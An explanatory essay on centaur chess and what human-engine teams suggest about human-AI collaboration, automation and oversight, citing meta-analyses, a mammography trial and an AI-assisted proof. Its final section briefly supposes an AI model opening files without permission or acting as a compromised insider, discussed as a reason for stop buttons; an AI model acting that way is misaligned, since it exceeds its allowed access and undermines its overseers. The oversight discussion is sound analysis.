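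The researchers then kept Maia fixed and replaced Leela with stronger and stronger versions. With the first of these, the expert and the trained manager still produced synergy, but neither did in the two more unequal teams. The oracle still achieved considerable synergy in those teams while rarely following Maia. So Maia was still useful in a few positions, but the realistic managers couldn't tell which ones.

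In the override model, *g* was still large in those few positions, but *p* was too low. Real operators can do things these managers couldn't, such as analysing a line further or running another engine. Maia and Leela also played without search, which made them much weaker than tournament engines. The experiment gives a plausible reason for the decline of centaurs, but it doesn't show when the decline happened.

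### Engines after 2017

In 2017, engines still evaluated positions mainly with rules that programmers had written and tuned. That December, DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. Its neural network estimated who was winning and which moves were worth considering, and a search used those estimates to choose moves. The results of the games were used to improve the network. AlphaZero beat Stockfish 8 in a 100-game match, with 28 wins and 72 draws. Leela is an open-source engine based on the same idea.

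In 2020, Stockfish adopted a neural network small enough to evaluate positions quickly, so the engine kept its very deep search and gained better judgement. This weakened the original case for centaurs, which rested on human strategic judgement.

Engines now draw so often from normal openings that testers have to start them from lopsided ones. In *ELO rating*, a forum discussion on the chess server Lichess, one participant explains that the main engine championship, TCEC, aims for openings in which White is about one pawn ahead and about as likely to win as to draw, since even an advantage of 0.80 pawns would almost always lead to a draw. My TCEC Experience's *Season 25 superfinal statistics* (2023) gives a draw rate of 50% for that year's final, which used openings chosen this way.

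The decisive games show that engines still make mistakes, because one engine sometimes wins a position that the other can't win with the colours reversed. In 2017, Zipproth listed where they make them: very closed positions, some endgames, and fortresses, which are defensive set-ups that the stronger side can't break down. Engines now have solved tables for every ending with up to seven pieces. According to the same participant on Lichess, these tables add less than 5 Elo points to Stockfish, which suggests that it rarely goes wrong in those endings even without them. None of this shows that a person could spot the remaining errors during a game.

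### Correspondence chess

If operators can still help anywhere, it should be in correspondence chess, where players have an average of five days per move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation permits engines, so its world championships are in effect very slow centaur tournaments.

The 33rd world correspondence chess championship final began in November 2022 with 17 players and ended in August 2025. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws and ten wins, and all ten wins were credited because the former champion Aleksandr Dronov died suddenly. The ten players who received those wins shared the title, while the other six had already drawn with him.

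The next final began in December 2024 with 15 players, because the federation could not find 17 qualified people willing to play. Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026) says 54% of the games had finished, all of them drawn.

The two finals together had about 183 games that ended normally, all of them draws. If 1.6% of such games ended in a win, 183 straight draws would happen about one time in twenty, so the true rate of wins is probably lower. The unfinished games could change this estimate a little, since players can agree to a draw early but usually need longer to win.

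Some games below the finals still have a winner. One participant in the Lichess discussion took this as evidence that "human piloting" is essential, especially in the opening, because of the horizon effect. Another replied that the losers had overruled their engines. In one qualifying game, Black recaptured a knight with the wrong piece, a six-pawn blunder that even a weak version of Stockfish detects almost immediately. The 2024 candidates' tournament had 136 draws and one decisive game at the time, and the losing move in that game was not among the engine's top five suggestions.

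Those games show that overriding the engine badly can lose. We can't conclude from the draws that good operators add nothing, because every player in these events has an engine, and two careful operators would draw with each other whether or not they improved on their engines' play. Testing this would require entering a current engine with nobody choosing its moves.

Nobody seems to have tested this directly, either in correspondence chess or at tournament speed. A participant in the Lichess discussion proposed a simple version, which was to join the federation, run Stockfish 17.1 for three minutes on each move, and see whether it drew every game. They did not know anyone willing to make the effort.

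## What does centaur chess tell us about automation and human oversight?

People outside chess have drawn two opposite lessons from centaurs. The hopeful one is that a person who works well with a machine will stay ahead of the machine alone. The pessimistic one is that this advantage is temporary, and the person eventually makes the team worse. Both are claims about performance. Whether a person should supervise a machine is a separate question, although people often use chess to argue about that too.

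### The hopeful lesson

Kasparov said in 2017 that he was sure his law held wherever people and machines work together. Tyler Cowen had already used freestyle chess as a model for the job market in *Average Is Over* (2013), where he argued that the people who did well would be those good at working with intelligent machines. But that same year he found it hard to see much of an advantage for centaurs over engines in chess itself, and doubted that they would keep one for long.

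Others repeated the example but left out the doubt. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, cited Cowen's book in an April 2015 speech about future warfare. According to *Work Details the Future of War at Army Defense College*, he said that a person and a machine together always beat a machine. But most of the games between centaurs and engines that Nickel counted in 2014 were draws.

By November 2015, Robert Work had made "human-machine teaming" central to the Third Offset Strategy, the Pentagon's plan to strengthen deterrence through new technology and ways of organising. Breaking Defense (2015) presented the idea as a way to use America's people, the one advantage that China couldn't copy or steal. In *Human-Machine Combat Teaming*, the defence analyst Scharre (2015) also used the name "centaur warfighting" and traced the idea to centaur chess.

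Some of these retellings left out the "better process", the most important part of Kasparov's claim. Route Fifty's *Man-machine combo key to future Defense innovation* (2015) quotes Jason Matheny, who then ran the US intelligence agencies' research organisation, as saying that a mediocre player with a mediocre chess computer "can beat any grandmaster and any top-of-the-art chess computer". Matheny went on to say that it was worth working out how best to pair analysts with machines, which is a more defensible reading of the 2005 tournament.

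Robert Work also used chess to calm fears about "killer robots". In Defense News' *human machine collaboration could be key to offset strategy* (2015), he describes a computer that runs through the possibilities and presents them to a human to use. But a person makes the final choice in a centaur by definition, so even if centaurs win at chess, that doesn't show whether an army would keep people in charge once they had become a disadvantage.

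### The pessimistic lesson

The writer Gwern Branwen argued the opposite in a Reddit comment, which avturchin (2018) reposted on the forum LessWrong as *Gwern about centaurs*. Branwen accused Cowen and Kasparov of encouraging complacency, saying there had never been a reason to expect engines to stop improving. In his view, the centaur era in chess lasted "barely a decade" before the human became a liability, and it would have been shorter if researchers had not lost interest in computer chess after Deep Blue. He thought it had lasted a year at best in the board game Go.

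His figure for chess is about right if we start counting in 2005, but centaurs still had a small lead in 2014, sixteen years after the first León match. His estimate for Go is less certain. He based it largely on how quickly DeepMind's Go programs pulled away from the best human players, and he acknowledged that a champion might have been able to spot the program's occasional delusions for a time.

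Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, applied the same history to programming in February 2026. He said that 15 to 20 years earlier, a person checking an engine's moves could beat an engine or a person alone, but that engines had since overtaken such teams. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*, he thinks software engineers and AI currently do better together than either does alone, but that this phase may be "very brief".

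Amodei's company sells AI that writes code, so he has an interest in the prediction, but that doesn't make it wrong. A stronger objection is that chess engines never have to work out what the goal is. One programmer commenting on the Slashdot summary said that most of their work was figuring out what a program should do, and that the coding was simple after that. The chess comparison fits the coding better than it fits deciding what the program should do.

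A LessWrong commenter raised a broader version of this objection against Branwen. The commenter doubted that we could generalise from chess and Go to everything else people do, because these games have a limited set of legal moves and both players can see everything relevant on the board. A doctor may know something about a patient that nobody has entered into the computer, whereas a chess operator has no private information about the position.

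Branwen replied that Cowen and Kasparov should then not have generalised from chess "back when the generalization was one they liked". This is a fair criticism, because anyone who treated the 2005 result as evidence about work in general has to treat the 2014 and 2017 results the same way. But it doesn't answer the objection, which would count against both lessons. We need evidence from other kinds of work to choose between them.

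### Do human–AI teams do better outside chess?

The broadest evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, who combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together, so they could test for both augmentation and synergy. Because the experiments used different scales, they converted each result to a standard measure called Hedges' g. Leaving aside a correction for small samples, it is

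g = (average score of the team − average score of the comparison group) / standard deviation

On average, the teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64), so there was augmentation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team did better than about 74% of people working without AI. But there was no synergy on average, because the teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23).

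The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the team beat both of them (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the team did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface, pool of participants and AI accuracy for different tasks. The last column in this table is a simple calculation of how often at least one partner would be right if their mistakes were unrelated:

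| Task | People alone | AI alone | Team | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

With the birds, the teams got most of the possible benefit of choosing the right partner each time, but with the hotel reviews they would have done better to always follow the AI. Shoresh and Loewenstein's simulated chess teams had the same problem when one partner was much stronger.

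The type of task mattered too. When teams chose from a fixed set of options, as chess players do, the average effect was negative (g = −0.27). When they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19) but not clearly different from zero.

These results support the pessimistic lesson for decisions that AI already makes better than people, but they are weaker evidence about the best possible teams. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so nearly all were centaurs in the chess sense. But many of the participants were students or online workers, and probably few had practice comparable to Stephen's 10,000 games. Only three experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance.

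### What has changed with newer AI?

The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract the results. Almost none of the studies overlap with those in the earlier analysis, but the averages are similar:

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
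|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Team compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The loss looks larger in 2026, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, and the loss shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. The agents may also have misread some studies, since the researchers checked only small samples by hand. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so many of the experiments probably used weaker models than today's.

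The new analysis gives somewhat more support to Kasparov's emphasis on process. Teams that divided the work between the person and the AI showed more augmentation and scored higher on synergy, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect of dividing the work. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that they tested many factors besides this one and that the studies differed in other ways, so dividing the work may not have caused the better results.

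Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the new analysis include a measurement of the AI working alone. The other 91% can show that AI helps people, but not whether adding a person improves on the AI alone. The León matches also lacked a measurement of the computers playing alone.

Gommers and colleagues (January 2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, followed about 106,000 women in a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, with no increase in false alarms. The trial is strong evidence of augmentation, and it was much closer to real use than most laboratory experiments. But no group had its scans read by AI alone, so we can't tell whether the radiologists improved on what the AI would have done without them.

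AI predictions also failed to improve radiologists' average performance in a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues, cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its opinion as independent of their own. A radiologist and an AI reading the same scan can easily make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) builds this mistake into a mathematical model. The model has two thresholds for how capable the AI is. Above the first, the AI's advice helps the person more than misusing it hurts them. Above the second, it is better to leave the person out. If the person and the AI share much of their information, the team beats both of them only when

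help threshold < AI capability < replacement threshold

The more the human's and the AI's information overlaps, the closer together the thresholds move, and the gap between them may disappear. If the overlap is small, even a weak AI is useful, and there is synergy up to the replacement threshold. This makes the objection about closed games more precise. In chess, the engine sees the whole position, and the operator's extra knowledge is mostly about how engines go wrong, which becomes less useful as engines improve. People who have information the AI lacks should remain useful for longer, but only while it lacks that information.

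### From finding to checking

A person's share of the work can also change in kind without disappearing. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper that solved a problem computer scientists had worked on for decades. It gives a method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects all the points in a network. The method makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network.

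The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), quotes three researchers as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The researchers verified, simplified and clarified those ideas. Cramton and Stephen did a larger share of the work in 2005, because they also chose many of the candidate moves.

People can check a proof more reliably than a chess move. A mathematician can follow a proof line by line even if they couldn't have found it. A chess engine gives a move, a score and some expected replies, but the reason the move is best may lie in thousands of other sequences of moves that the engine examined and didn't show. The operator can test a few of these, mostly by running an engine again. So the researchers' role may last longer than the operator's did, though proof-checking software can take over part of it.

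### Performance and oversight

A chess operator's job is to raise the score. Both sides agree on what counts as winning, the result is visible within hours, and a bad decision can lose at most one game. If operators stop improving the score, the only reason to keep them would be that people enjoy the game more with them.

Someone who oversees an AI system may be there to notice that it is pursuing the wrong goal, to take responsibility for a decision, or to stop the system. An experiment that measures only accuracy or speed would count the time this takes as a loss. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues note that augmentation can be the right thing to measure when full automation is ruled out for legal, ethical or safety reasons, or when the AI doesn't share human values.

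A simple calculation shows when a check is worth its cost. Suppose that a fraction *f* of tasks would go seriously wrong, that the overseer notices and prevents a fraction *d* of those failures, that each failure does harm *H*, and that checking costs *c* per task, including false alarms. Then

value of the check per task = f × d × H − c

As an invented example, suppose one task in 10,000 causes harm equal to the value of 1,000 ordinary tasks, and checking each task uses up 1% of its value. On average, an overseer who catches a fifth of the failures saves 2% of a task's value per task, so the check is worth having even though it slows down the other 9,999 tasks. In chess, the harm from a failure, *H*, is never more than one point, so serious failures can't justify checking in the same way.

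People disagree about how much weight to give *H*. Kasparov (2026), in *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I’m Still Rooting for AI*, accepts that AI carries serious risks but complains that predictions of the end of the world lack specifics. Friedel (2026), in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*, quotes him as saying that "the danger comes from humans" and that the machine amplifies both good and bad. If he is right, someone also has to oversee the person in charge of the machine.

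### What chess suggests about overseers

Chess history is more discouraging about *d*. In the invented example, an overseer who catches fewer than one failure in ten costs more than they save. Recent centaurs and correspondence players can rarely tell when a modern engine is wrong, so their approval of its moves adds very little.

People also make checking mistakes that have nothing to do with skill. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists several: people accept wrong advice because the system seems authoritative, reject good advice because they don't understand it, and step in when the AI would have done better alone. They also become less watchful after a long run of correct answers, which is a particular problem when serious failures are rare. Günes made the first of these mistakes when he missed the winning queen check in 2014.

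Making someone responsible for decisions they can't assess may give the public a person to hold to account, but it won't prevent many failures. Another reader commenting on the Slashdot summary quoted the writer Cory Doctorow's term "reverse centaur", which means a machine's head on a human body, with the person serving the machine.

Competition also makes human oversight harder to keep. The freestyle teams that let their engines play automatically in 2007 gave up little, because only the score mattered. A company or an army that competes on speed has a similar incentive to drop its checks, even when those checks protect people outside the competition. The rules of the León matches required a human to decide every move on both sides, so neither player could gain by handing over control. A safety rule can work the same way, as long as it binds all the serious competitors.

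A person can oversee some kinds of work without understanding them better than the machine does. A chess arbiter can stop a game between two grandmasters without being able to beat either of them, because the arbiter only has to recognise a breach of the rules. The Next Web reports a similar argument from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (*Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, October 2026). He wants companies to treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised, and says an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task.

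That person would still need to know when to use the power. A stop button is likely to help most with failures like a model opening files without permission, which is easier to catch than subtly bad advice. Stopping a system can also create problems. In November 2026, KQED's *The Problem with Having a Superhuman Teammate (with Jon Kleinberg)* warned that brilliant AI partners could leave people with tasks they can't finish. A player who switched off the engine halfway through a complicated attack would have to find the remaining moves alone. Being able to stop a system is therefore much more useful if the system works in stages that people can safely take over or abandon.
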